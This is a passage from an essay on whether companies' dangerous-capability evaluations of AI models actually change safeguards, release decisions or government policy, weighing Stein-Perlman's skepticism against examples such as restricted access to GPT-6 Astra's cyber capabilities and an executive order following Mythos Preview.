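In a comment on his own critique of the companies' reports, Stein-Perlman suggested that dangerous-capability evaluations might not really matter. He did not expect the results to affect safeguards, training or deployment much in practice, although the usual case for evaluations is that they let companies learn about risks and respond. One reason for his doubt was that he considers the companies' frameworks weak or vague. He allowed that evaluations might inform others, such as governments, but wrote, "I don't really see it." He drew no firm conclusion, and he still called evaluations a crucial part of preparing for models that might be very dangerous.

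The best evidence that companies care what the tests found is that they have since limited their own products. OpenAI put safeguards on ChatGPT agent without proof that they were needed. In September 2026, it gave only a limited group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities, as Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability before publishing the weights.

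Stein-Perlman could answer that companies still released every one of these models. The results changed the terms of release, but companies may have wanted some of those terms anyway, to avoid lawsuits or a conflict with the government. The examples are also better evidence for testing than for publishing, since each company knew its own results before the public did.

His doubt about governments has held up less well. The announcement of Mythos Preview helped produce an executive order within about two months, from an administration that had mocked AI safety rules a year earlier. But a striking claim from the company was apparently enough to start the process that led to the order. No government has yet changed course in a comparable way because of the methods, margins of error and baselines in a published report.
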